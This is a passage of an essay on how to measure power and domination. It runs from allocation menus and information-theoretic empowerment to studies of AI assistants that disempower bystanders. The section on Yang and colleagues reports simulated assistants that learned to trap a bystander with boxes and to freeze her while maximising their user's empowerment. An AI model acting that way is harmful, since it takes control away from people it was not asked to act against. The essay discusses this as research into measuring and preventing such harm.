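If Ruth is non-bossy, all the reports that bring her a given office, such as the large one, have the same effect on Sam and Tess, so she can't have more outcomes to select for them than for herself. If she is non-autarkic, all the reports that have the same effect on Sam and Tess bring her the same office, so she can't have fewer. Basteck and Lojkine prove that any two of the three conditions (non-bossiness, non-autarky and menus of equal size whatever the others report) imply the third.

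A small change makes Ruth bossy, which for Basteck and Lojkine means that she has more power over others than freedom for herself. She still takes her favourite office, but her ranking of the other two now decides who chooses next. Sam chooses next if she ranks the larger one higher, and otherwise Tess does. Ruth's menu for herself still has three entries, but her menu for the others now has six.

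This distinction matters for domination because it changes what Ruth gives up by interfering, which the menu sizes alone don't show. If she wants the large office, she can improve Sam's position under the original rule only by accepting a worse office herself. Under the bossy rule she can reward or punish him and lose nothing, so Ingham and Lovett's cost of interfering, *c*, is zero. Non-bossiness guarantees only that *c* is above zero, and it will be tiny if Ruth barely cares which office she has.

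### Taking turns or trading

Sam might ask for a procedure that doesn't put Ruth first. Basteck and Lojkine show that unequal menus are unavoidable if a strategy-proof procedure is also efficient, meaning that no other allocation would benefit someone without harming anyone else. Whenever all *n* people rank the objects identically, one person's menu must have *n* entries, another's *n* − 1, and so on down to 1. If groups can't manipulate the procedure either and everyone's preferences are random, the average menu has (*n* + 1)/2 entries under every such procedure. With three offices the average is always two, so a different procedure can only redistribute freedom between people.

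The main alternative to taking turns is top trading cycles. Everyone starts with one office and points to the owner of the office she likes best. Whenever the pointing forms a circle, each person in it takes the office of the person she is pointing to and leaves, and the rest point again. Someone who likes her own office best points to herself and keeps it.

Suppose a fourth colleague, Una, joins, and each of the four already has an office. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

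- Sam: Ruth's office, Tess's, Una's, his own;
- Tess: Ruth's office, Una's, Sam's, her own;
- Una: Ruth's office, Tess's, Sam's, her own.

What Sam gets then depends entirely on what Ruth wants.

| Ruth wants | Sam gets |
|---|---|
| Sam's office | Ruth's, his first choice |
| Una's office | Tess's, his second choice |
| Tess's office | Una's, his third choice |
| Her own office | His own, his last choice |

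If Ruth wants Una's office, for instance, she and Una exchange. Tess can no longer have either office, so she points to Sam, who likes hers best of those left, and they exchange too. If Ruth keeps her own office, Tess and Una exchange and Sam keeps his.

Ruth's menu for Sam therefore has four entries, the most possible. When people take turns, one person's menu for another never has more than two entries, but the last in line has no choice. Top trading cycles let every colleague choose freely among all four offices when the others have certain preferences. Basteck and Lojkine prove that, with four or more people, no efficient procedure that resists group manipulation can both give everyone a completely free choice under some preferences of the others and limit everyone's menu for any other person to two entries.

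### Whose interests power serves

A menu of two offices counts the same whether Sam hardly notices the difference between them or would hate one. Daniele De Luca's *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) instead ties power to people's payoffs. It defines A's actual power over B as B acting for A's sake, and A's potential power over B as how much A's sympathy or hostility could change B's welfare.

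His "Lutheran Game" shows why he needs both actual and potential power. God chooses between saving Man, which is worth 100 to Man, and damning him, which is worth −100. God is indifferent between the two, and Man can do nothing. If God is merciful, God acts for Man's sake, so by the first definition Man has actual power over God. A slave would likewise have actual power over an owner who acted for her sake. Only potential power runs in the expected direction, with God having total potential power over Man.

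In another of De Luca's games, four peasants work for a landowner who makes no decisions. If one peasant works for the landowner's benefit, wages fall, but that peasant earns more than the rest. If all four do the same, they all end up poorer. The landowner has actual power without potential power, so he benefits from the peasants' submission but cannot interfere with them.

De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, measures A's potential power over B as a fraction. The numerator is the difference between B's payoffs when A wants only to help B and when A wants only to harm B, with everyone else pursuing their own interests. The denominator is the difference between B's payoffs when everyone, including B, tries to help B and when everyone tries to harm B. A score of 1 means A alone controls B's welfare, and 0 means A has no effect on it.

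Suppose the first three colleagues take turns again, and Sam values the large office at 10, the medium one at 9 and the small one at 0. Ruth can give him 10 by leaving the large office or 9 by taking it. That difference of 1, divided by the full range of 10, makes her power over him 0.1. If he values the medium office at only 1, her power is 0.9, although her menu for him has two entries in both cases. The fraction measures how much her choice matters relative to everything that could happen to Sam within the game, but it would be the same if every payoff were a thousand times larger. It also depends on an assumption about which equilibrium people will reach when a game has several.

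### Does the first chooser dominate anyone?

Menus capture unused power well if they list the outcomes one person can select for another. In List's example, when Henry's master is indifferent, Henry's menu for himself contains both market and home, as a free citizen's would, because it holds the master's attitude fixed. But the master's menu for Henry also contains both options, whatever the master wants, because it includes the outcome of every report he could have made. A measure of domination should therefore count what others can select for a person.

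By this count, however, Ruth has as much power over Sam as the master has over Henry. She can deprive Sam of the large office, and nobody can overrule her. Basteck and Lojkine suggest that their idea of power comes close to Pettit's concern with domination, because it covers the influence people have over others while pursuing their own ends. Pettit's concern is narrower. Sam has little reason to flatter Ruth over an office, especially if the colleagues draw lots for the order every year. He would have strong reason to flatter her if the three objects were doses of a scarce medicine, only one of them large enough to cure him, and Ruth always chose first, but the menus would still have 3, 2 and 1 entries.

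Constraints on power are harder to include than stakes. A judge who can convict or acquit a defendant has a menu of two for him, like Henry's master. The law may require her to acquit for lack of evidence, and a higher court may reverse her if she doesn't. The mechanism can include appeals, and her menu then shrinks whenever the higher court would correct her. But she can still break a legal duty, so leaving every forbidden verdict out of her menu assumes that judges never break the law. Including them all ignores any restraint the law places on her. Counting outcomes can't settle which verdicts to include, because that depends on how reliably someone would hold her to account.

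## A gatekeeper and a locked room: control measured in bits

Counting the outcomes a person can select assumes that she can bring about each one for certain, but information theory can also measure her control when she can't. If she can reliably produce any of *N* outcomes, the channel from her actions to the outcome has a capacity of log₂ *N* bits, so Ruth's choice of three offices gives her about 1.58 bits of control. If her choices sometimes fail, or two of them lead to the same result, the capacity is lower.

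Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, turned this capacity into a general measure of control. They wanted a quantity that could guide any animal or robot without a designer having to specify its goals. Sugar helps a bacterium, social status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and in each case having more of it opens up more options. They define an agent's empowerment as

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ),

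where A₁, …, Aₙ are its next *n* actions and Sₙ is what it senses just after the last of them. To calculate the maximum, we work out how likely each sensor reading is after each possible sequence, then look for the mix of sequences that makes the reading most informative about which one the agent chose.

The number of actions open to an agent is a poor substitute for its empowerment. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) describes an agent that can move left, move right or stay put on a line of three squares. From the middle square, its three actions have three different results, so its empowerment over one step is 1.58 bits. At either end, one of the moves runs into the wall and has the same result as staying put, so the agent's empowerment is only 1 bit.

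Klyubin and his co-authors count only effects that the agent itself perceives. If a neurosurgeon sees that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but the patient never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The restriction suits a robot finding its way around but not a measure of domination, because an owner who leaves orders with his foreman and never learns the results still has power over his slave. To measure one person's power over another, we can instead use the channel from the first person's actions to the second person's situation.

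### The gatekeeper's unused bit

Suppose a lodger can go to any of four rooms off a corridor, and each morning a gatekeeper can lock the corridor door. If he locks it, she has to stay in the hall. She always wants to go to one of the rooms and is equally likely to choose any of them.

If the gatekeeper always leaves the door open, her choice determines where she ends up, and the mutual information between her choice and her location is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. His behaviour never varies, so knowing what he did doesn't help anyone guess where she is, and his actual influence is 0 bits.

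His capacity is 1 bit because her location would always reveal whether he had locked the door. She would be in the hall if he had and in one of the rooms if he hadn't. When he locks it, she ends up in the hall whatever she chooses, so her own influence falls to 0.

The table gives the same quantities, in bits, for gatekeepers who lock the door at random with different frequencies.

| How often he locks the door | Her influence on where she ends up | His actual influence | His capacity |
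|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One morning in 100 | 1.98 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Half of all mornings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gatekeeper's actual influence is 0 in both the first and last rows. Mutual information depends on variation, so a gatekeeper who always shuts her out scores the same as one who never does. The measure therefore doesn't capture his power or how much he interferes with her.

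Capacity does measure power the gatekeeper isn't using, because, as Capdepuy explains, it doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves. Republicans make the same point about the kindly owner. If the gatekeeper becomes kinder, he moves up the table, but his capacity stays at 1 bit. In the first row, the difference between 0 and 1 bit is his unused power.

The lodger's own influence doesn't reveal that power. It is 2 bits in the first row, the same as if the corridor had no door, and in general it falls in proportion to how often he locks her out. This makes it similar to Carter and Kramer's measure of freedom. An analyst therefore has to calculate both people's capacities to know whether one dominates the other.

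Capdepuy describes two situations in which one agent's control depends on another's restraint or help. In the first, two agents stand outside a bathroom that holds only one of them, and each can stay where it is or try to go in or out. While the bathroom is empty, each has 1 bit of empowerment. Once one goes in, the other has none. The agent inside also has 1 bit, but Capdepuy points out that being inside is preferable to waiting outside an empty bathroom, because the agent inside keeps its bit whatever the other does.

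In the second situation, the agents stand beside a well. Either can climb in, but neither can get out without the other's help. The one in the well has no empowerment, and the one outside has 1 bit, because it can help or not. It would still have 1 bit after helping, so an agent that cared only about its own empowerment would have no reason to help. The agent outside can keep the other trapped by doing nothing, so it has power over the other without interfering.

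The gatekeeper's capacity depends on the lodger's habits, a weakness the table doesn't show. Suppose she comes to prefer the hall and stays there by choice on half of all mornings. Finding her in the hall no longer proves that he locked the door, and his capacity falls to about 0.32 bits, the same as for the light switch that works half the time. If she stops using the rooms altogether, it falls to 0. By this measure, a slave who had stopped wanting anything her owner might refuse would be free of his power, which is the conclusion republicans set out to avoid.

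The obvious remedy is to calculate his capacity as if the lodger wanted to get in, whether or not she does at present. This resembles List's model, in which the preferences of both master and slave vary across possible worlds. But it adds to the original definition, which treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

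### Acting on what one observes

Klyubin and his co-authors' formula assumes that the agent commits to all *n* actions in advance, so it can underestimate the agent's control. Suppose the lodger may arrive at either end of a corridor with a room on each side. If she has decided beforehand to take the door on her left, the room she enters depends on where she arrives, and her plan gives her no control over it. If she can see where she is before choosing, she can always reach the room she wants, which is 1 bit of control.

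But once people act on what they see, mutual information no longer distinguishes one person's influence from the other's. Suppose the gatekeeper tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to open the door, and the lodger comes in if it is open and goes home if it isn't. Over ten days, the mutual information between the records of the door and of her movements is 10 bits. It would also be 10 bits if she tossed the coin and told him whether she was coming in, and he opened the door only if she was.

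The information theorist James Massey introduced a quantity in 1990 that uses the order of events to separate the two cases. The directed information from a sequence *X* to a sequence *Y* is

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

For each day *i*, directed information measures how much the *X*s so far reduce uncertainty about that day's *Y*, beyond what the earlier *Y*s already reveal. When the gatekeeper tosses the coin, the directed information from the door to her movements is 10 bits, and in the other direction it is 0. When she tosses the coin instead of the gatekeeper, the two values swap. They add up to the mutual information, provided that neither includes any influence of an event on an earlier one.

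For agents that observe as they act, Capdepuy redefined empowerment as the largest directed information from an agent's actions to its observations that any way of responding could produce. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of this for a person working alongside a robot. It stresses that the maximising behaviour only serves to score the person's situation and does not predict what she will do. The formula also leaves out her goals, although other measures include them.

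### Measuring how far someone can be influenced

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, look at influence from the receiving end. They define an agent's plasticity as the largest directed information from its observations to its actions that any environment in a given set could produce:

P = max I(O → A).

An agent that ignores everything it sees has a plasticity of 0. Any other agent's plasticity depends partly on which environments are in the set. If the set contains only a gatekeeper who never locks the door, the lodger has nothing to react to, so her plasticity is 0. If it also contains gatekeepers who sometimes lock it, her plasticity is 1 bit, because she goes in when the door is open and turns back when it is locked.

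Adding environments to the set can never lower the result, so anyone using the measure has to decide how many unlikely versions of the gatekeeper to include. List's possible worlds and Ingham and Lovett's ignorable types raise the same problem, and information theory doesn't solve it.

An agent's environment can be another agent. The lodger then observes the gatekeeper's actions and he observes hers, so information flowing from her observations to her actions is information flowing from his actions to hers. Her plasticity towards him therefore equals his empowerment over her, and his plasticity towards her equals her empowerment over him. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns one measure into the other. A measure of domination therefore doesn't need separate scores for one person's power and the other's exposure to it.

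Abel and colleagues illustrate the result with a poker game between Alice and Bob. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from, which makes her more empowered and increases how much her play can influence Bob's.

An agent's empowerment and plasticity provably limit each other. For any given agent and environment over the same period, the two cannot add up to more than the information that the agent's actions could hold or that its observations could hold, whichever is smaller. If a woman and a man send each other ten yes-or-no signals each, the limit is 10 bits. If her signals determine all ten bits of his, they use up that limit, and his signals can have no influence on hers.

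In another of their examples, a mouse lives in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and in the rooms between, it works some of the time. The mouse has the most empowerment where the lever always works. It has the most plasticity where the lever never works, because it receives the most new information from outside there.

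One person's gain in power need not come at another's expense. The limit applies to influence under the policies that two agents are actually following, but not to their capacities, because calculating each person's capacity involves a different assumption about how the two of them behave. Schmidt's gunslingers could therefore each have the greatest possible capacity to influence the other.

Plasticity can also give the wrong result when a powerful person follows strict rules. Suppose the gatekeeper opens the door each morning if the lodger bowed to him the evening before, and otherwise locks it. His choice depends entirely on what she has already done, so the directed information from the door to her actions is 0, even if she has bowed every evening for years. She has some empowerment because she can determine whether the door opens by choosing whether to bow, so by these measures she controls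 him.

Abel and colleagues prove that every deterministic environment produces this result. They explain that an environment that could not have been otherwise gives the agent nothing to react to. That is reasonable for the laws of physics, but the gatekeeper could have chosen another rule. The measure counts his power over her only if the set of environments includes the other rules he could have followed.

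### Autonomy from one's surroundings

Nils Bertschinger and his co-authors had earlier asked how far a system's next state depends on the system itself. *Autonomy* (2008) proposes to measure this as

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …),

where *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. This is how much the system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state once the history of the environment is known.

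Suppose the lodger visits the four rooms in rotation, one a day, and the door is always open. Her surroundings never change and her present room determines the next one, so her autonomy is 2 bits. If instead the gatekeeper posts a notice each evening naming a room at random, and she goes there, her autonomy is 0 bits, because the notice determines her next room and her present room adds no further information about it.

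These results seem right, but she would also score 0 if she rolled a four-sided die each morning to choose a room, since her present room would not help predict the next. She could score above 0 for choosing spontaneously only if her state included her plans as well as her location. Bertschinger (2009), in a research summary also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, which makes sense for a measure that depends on what a system carries over from one moment to the next.

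The lodger who visits the rooms in rotation scores 2 bits whether there is a kind gatekeeper or none at all, so this measure also fails to detect unused power. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021) gives a general reason. Such values, when calculated from an agent's observed activity, depend on the environment in which researchers observed it, so they are not intrinsic to the agent.

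Another difficulty arises when the system can affect its environment. Suppose the notice names the four rooms in rotation, and the lodger always goes to the room it names. The gatekeeper may have written the notice as an order, or the lodger may have written it to tell him which room to unlock. The notices and movements are the same in both cases. Her autonomy is 0 bits if we take the notice into account and 2 bits if we leave it out.

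*Autonomy* recommends taking the environment into account when the system cannot influence it, and leaving it out when the system fully controls it. Choosing between these requires knowing who is in control, which is what we wanted to use the measure to find out. For cases in between, the article offers a "causal" version of the measure that works if the structure of the interaction is already known.

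Even the causal version has trouble when a result depends on a combination of causes. In a corridor with a switch at each end, either switch reverses the same light. If two people set the switches by tossing coins, neither switch's position alone gives any information about whether the light is on, but the two together determine it. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) deals with such cases by splitting the measure in two. One part is information about the agent's next state that only its present state provides. The other is information that appears only when its present state and its environment are considered together. The split reveals joint influence but still doesn't attribute that influence to either side.

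### What a bit leaves out

Suppose the gatekeeper can also turn a lamp in the hall red or green, and nothing else depends on the colour. His capacity to control the lamp is 1 bit, the same as his capacity to keep the lodger out of every room. If the lamp had 16 colours, his capacity to control it would be 4 bits, while the power to kill or spare someone is only 1 bit.

Klyubin and his co-authors knew that their measure, empowerment, counts control whether or not it is useful. They imagine an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. If evolution favoured empowerment, the animal would keep both its eyes and its flash, even if the flash served no purpose.

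We can tell the door from the lamp by calculating how much each changes the lodger's own empowerment. Locking the door reduces it from 2 bits to 0, while changing the lamp's colour leaves it at 2. Researchers can measure such losses in experiments. But the loss would be 2 bits whether all four rooms were empty cupboards or one of them held the only medicine that could save her life.

Capacity also doesn't reflect the law unless we add something to represent it. A gatekeeper who would go to prison for locking the door has the same 1 bit as one who may lock it as he pleases. So does any neighbour strong enough to wedge it shut, which makes domination very common on this measure.

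One solution is to limit what the powerful person can spend. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as the capacity available to a system given the energy its actions use, and a legal penalty can take the place of energy. Suppose every gatekeeper can spend an average of $10 a day on fines for locking the door. With a fine of $20, he could lock it half the time, and his capacity would still be 1 bit. With a fine of $100, he could lock it only one day in ten, and his capacity would be about 0.47 bits. With a fine of $1,000, it would be about 0.08 bits.

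This gives degrees of power that depend on the law and not on the gatekeeper's kindness. But the $10 is arbitrary, as was the range of preferences when we expressed Ingham and Lovett's cost of interfering in money. An average also suits an act that someone might repeat every day better than one he needs to commit only once, since an owner who can afford to kill his slave on one day in a thousand has nearly as much power over her as one who can afford to do it on any day.

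Even with penalties included, measures of influence do not separate domination from legitimate reliance. Suppose a pupil answers ten true-or-false questions exactly as a good teacher has taught her, and a slave obeys ten yes-or-no orders. If both options are equally likely each time, the pupil and the slave each have a plasticity of 10 bits, and the teacher has as much empowerment over the pupil as the owner has over the slave. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) notes that high plasticity can reflect beneficial adaptivity. The pupil, for example, could not learn from her teacher without it.

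Plasticity takes the way a person responds as given, so it doesn't measure the penalty she would face for responding differently. If the pupil thinks her teacher is wrong about a question, she can write her own answer and lose at most a mark, whereas the slave can be whipped for the same independence.

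## A bystander beside someone else's assistant: measuring lost influence in an experiment

Locking the corridor door reduces the lodger's influence over where she ends up by 2 bits. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured losses of this kind in computer simulations to find out whether an AI assistant that tries to help one person, the user, takes influence away from another, the bystander. One of their examples is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their own work. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, found 58 studies on the risks that arise when assistants built around one user involve other people.

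### Influence under the policies people follow

Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the policies everyone actually follows. Over *n* steps from a state *s*, it is

E(s, π) = I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | S₀ = s),

where the *A*s are the person's actions, Sₙ is the state after the last of them, and π is the assistant's policy. Unlike Klyubin and his co-authors' empowerment, it involves no search for the most informative way of acting. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, adopted it partly for a practical reason: they had data on how people were behaving, but not on how they might behave under some better policy. They trained assistants to increase it, including one for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025)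 applies the idea to language models, which learn to fill in text that is easy to predict and leave the rest to the user.

Suppose a bystander in a narrow hallway steps left, steps right or stays put equally often. If both sides are free, her effective empowerment over one step is 1.58 bits. If the assistant pushes a box against her left side, stepping left has the same result as staying put, and her effective empowerment falls to 0.92 bits. Her capacity would be 1 bit, because she could stop trying to step left and instead step right half the time and stay put the other half. A second box on her right would reduce both measures to 0.

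To score a whole episode, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment at every step, giving later steps slightly less weight. If J(π) is this total, the disempowerment that an assistant causes is

D = J(π_ref) − J(π),

where π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant in the same surroundings. If the box stays beside her for ten steps, and the reference assistant would have left it alone, she loses nearly 7 bits before any discounting.

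An older approach, used in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), measures a robot's side effects by identifying the states it has made harder to reach. But a person can still reach a place after losing control over when she goes there. If an assistant wheeled the bystander from room to room on a fixed timetable, she would still get to every room, but she couldn't affect when. Effective empowerment would record this loss of control.

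### Helping the user at the bystander's cost

Yang and colleagues give a condition under which an assistant's choices add up to disempowerment. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's total empowerment from then on and lowers the bystander's by at least some amount δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant would, added up over the states it visits. If the rest of its behaviour raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε, their theorem is that she loses overall whenever

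η × δ > ε.

Suppose the assistant spends ten steps beside the hallway. At each step it takes a trade-off action with probability 0.9, while the reference assistant would do so with probability 0.2. Then η = 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. If the bystander loses at least 0.3 bits from each of these actions, she loses at least 2.1 bits in total, which outweighs gains of up to 2 bits elsewhere. The inequality doesn't include the size of the user's gain, which only explains why an assistant trained to help the user would keep choosing such actions.

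However, the accounting seems to allow double counting. The cost of an action, as the paper defines it, already includes everything that follows from the action, so the sum can count a single loss once for every move that leads to it. Suppose an assistant first does something worth 5 bits to the bystander, then takes ten moves that together bring about one loss of 1 bit. Suppose also that at each of the ten, the reference assistant would have chosen a move that avoided the loss. The bystander ends up 4 bits better off, but the sum puts her losses at 10 bits, so the theorem predicts that she is worse off. The theorem is therefore more useful as a description of how disempowerment happens than as a test for it.

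### Boxes in a hallway

The simulations take place in Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each follow a planned route to their own goal square. Each earns a point for reaching her goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Neither person's points depend on the other's, so they have no reason to compete. The assistant that maximises the user's empowerment doesn't know where anyone is going. It learns by trial and error over 250 rounds of training, with episodes of 50 steps.

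Some assistants have a body that takes up a square. Some of these can only push the boxes next to them, while others can also pull them. Assistants without a body can move any box on the grid, and in one version they can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

The program that generates the layouts surrounds the user with boxes and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route. The user therefore starts with much to gain from help, while the bystander starts with a clear route that an assistant can easily make worse. The results show what can happen in worlds like these, but they don't estimate how often it happens in homes or offices.

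The program estimates empowerment by sampling. For each first action a person could take, it simulates everyone else moving at random, and then everyone moving at random for the next few steps. After many repetitions, it calculates how well the first action predicts where the person ends up. Unlike the formula, the estimate ignores the assistant's real policy during these steps, so training affects it only through where the assistant has already put itself and the boxes. If an assistant had learned to block the hallway with a box whenever the bystander came near, the estimate would treat this as no more likely than chance until the box was in place.

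### What raised and lowered disempowerment

The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layouts stayed the same.

The effect of the objective is clearest in 110 variations of one layout, which differed only in the positions of the goals and a key that people had to collect first. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not block it with a box.

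Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander earned more points than before and the user earned fewer. In the one layout for which they report the comparison, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. This remedy requires information about what actions each bystander can take, which would be hard to get in a crowd.

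The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) compared assistants with different abilities in hand-designed layouts. An assistant that could push and pull shoved a box into the hallway and trapped the bystander, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. An assistant that could only push helped the user less but reduced the bystander's influence about as much.

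Assistants without bodies still blocked the bystander with boxes. The assistant that could freeze her did so increasingly often as training went on, although it was rewarded only for the user's empowerment. The more it froze her, the more empowerment the user had, presumably because a bystander who stands still is less likely to get in the way.

In the current version, Yang and colleagues report that disempowerment does not rise steadily with capability. A plausible reason is that a new ability also gives the assistant new harmless ways to help the user. An assistant that can pull can take a box back out of the hallway, and one without a body can free the user without standing in the hallway. Whether the assistant uses these options depends on its objective. In the hand-designed layout, the assistant that could pull never moved the box back, because its reward did not depend on the bystander.

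The percentages need careful interpretation because the definition counts any loss, however small, as disempowerment. If an assistant had no effect, estimation errors would still make the bystander's score fall in about half of the environments. A rate of 106 in 110 is far above that, but a rate of 27 per cent is hard to interpret without the size of the losses. The first version classed a group of layouts as disempowering although the bystander's empowerment was on average only 0.59 per cent lower than with a random assistant, a difference that was not statistically significant.

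### Compared with which assistant?

The reference in these experiments is an assistant that acts at random. A different reference can change the size of the score and even its sign, as the gatekeeper example shows. The table gives the lodger's loss in bits, first relative to having no gatekeeper and then relative to a gatekeeper who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to lock the door.

| How often he locks the door | Her influence | Loss compared with no gatekeeper | Loss compared with a coin-tossing gatekeeper |
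|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| One morning in 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| Half of all mornings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A gatekeeper who locks her out one morning in 100 slightly reduces her influence under the first comparison but adds almost a whole bit under the second. A random assistant on the grid is similar to the coin-tosser, since it pushes boxes around and may block the hallway by accident. The score could therefore show a gain even when the bystander is worse off than she would be with no assistant.

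Research on side effects faced the same difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that is penalised for any irreversible change from the starting state. It has a reason to take a dish of sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the penalty is instead based on what would have happened had the robot done nothing throughout, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Their own solution compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and follows the consequences of both.

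The right reference for measuring disempowerment depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to allow assistants in a hospital needs to know how patients would fare without them. Comparing with the random reference instead isolates the effect of what the assistant has learned. In the 110 variations, the researchers compared the last five rounds of training with the first five, when the assistant had learned very little.

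Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, compared simulated car-rental markets with assistants to the same markets without them. In 30 markets, they gave half of the customers an assistant that could cancel unwanted extras, and let the sellers change their prices in response. A simpler model had predicted that customers without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day. The average increase was $0.38, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bystanders can even benefit, as *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports from an experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups of three. When some players let an AI negotiate for them, the other players' gains rose by 21.6 per cent.

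Both of these studies measured how well people did, and a bystander may get better offers while having less say in what happens.

### An assistant that could block the hallway but never does

Suppose an assistant can seal the hallway at any moment but has learned to leave it open. The bystander loses no influence compared with having no assistant there, and she gains some compared with having one that acts at random. Like the lodger's own influence, the score measures an effect of using power but not subjection to it. Only a measure of what she could secure if the assistant worked against her as much as it could would show that subjection.

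The bystander can also be disempowered without being dominated. Republicans understand interference as intentional, but the assistant that leaves a box in the hallway has no aim that concerns her, and the user didn't ask it to put the box there. Her loss resembles one caused by a storm blowing the box into place. But if the user knew what the assistant could do and was free to direct it against her, the user would have power over her even on days when the assistant did not move the box, and the score for those days would still be 0.

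The simulated user and bystander also follow the same fixed rules whichever assistant is present, an assumption Yang and colleagues make so that any difference in the score comes from the assistant. A real bystander might ask the user to have the box moved, which would reduce her loss. She might also stay on good terms with the user for fear of being shut in, as a slave flatters her owner. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) allow for people who adapt to a robot's past actions.

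Letting the bystander in the grid world adapt might not increase the measured loss. A bystander who had learned to avoid the hallway would lose little when it was blocked, like the lodger who stops using the rooms.

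## A control panel with scrambled buttons: influence that achieves no goal

Measures of influence capture how much a person's actions affect what happens, not whether she can get what she wants. When an assistant blocks a hallway, a bystander's effective empowerment falls by the same amount whether or not she wanted to go that way. Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead.

### Counting attainable goals

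Suppose a woman recovering at home from an operation has a panel with four buttons, which bring her water, turn up the heating, open the front door and call a nurse. Nobody knows which of these she will want next. For each one, we can still ask how likely she would be to get it if she tried. Heitzig and Potham call this her capability for that goal. It depends on how she would act, including any mistakes she would make, and on what everyone else is doing. A goal she attains later counts for slightly less than one she attains at once. Her individual power is

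I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is her capability for goal *g*, the sum runs over a list of goals she might have, and ζ is an exponent greater than 1. If all four buttons work and we ignore delays, each capability is 1 and her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase people's power without having to guess people's goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they tested an earlier version of the idea on a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. The robot had no information about which square she was trying to reach, so every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

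They derive the formula for individual power from seven requirements. Four of these together force it to be based on a sum over goals: all goals count alike, greater capability for any goal means more power, a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. The other three settle the details:

- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so the formula has to favour reliability.
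- Discounting every capability by the same factor must not change which of two situations gives more power. Together with the preference for reliability, this forces an exponent greater than 1.
- Power over two unrelated matters must be the sum of the power over each, which forces the logarithm.

The exponent determines how much reliability matters. Someone who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit of power whatever the exponent. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, she can attain any of four goals with probability 1/2. With an exponent of 1, the sum is 4 × 1/2 = 2 and she still has 1 bit. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and she has 0 bits.

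Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of 2 for reasons of symmetry. If one of *k* results occurs at random whatever a person does, an exponent of 2 gives her −log₂ *k* bits, the negative of what she would have if she controlled the result completely. This symmetry gives no reason to think that people value reliability to exactly that degree.

Capability takes mistakes into account, so adding buttons can reduce the woman's power. Suppose each button serves a different goal, and she is about 20 times as likely to press the right one as any particular wrong one. With an exponent of 2, her power is greatest with 19 buttons, at about 2.4 bits. With 100 buttons it falls to about 1.5 bits, because she presses the right one only 17 per cent of the time. Her empowerment rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits over the same range, because it is calculated as if she could use the buttons in whatever way conveys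 the most information.

### What an observer could learn about her goal

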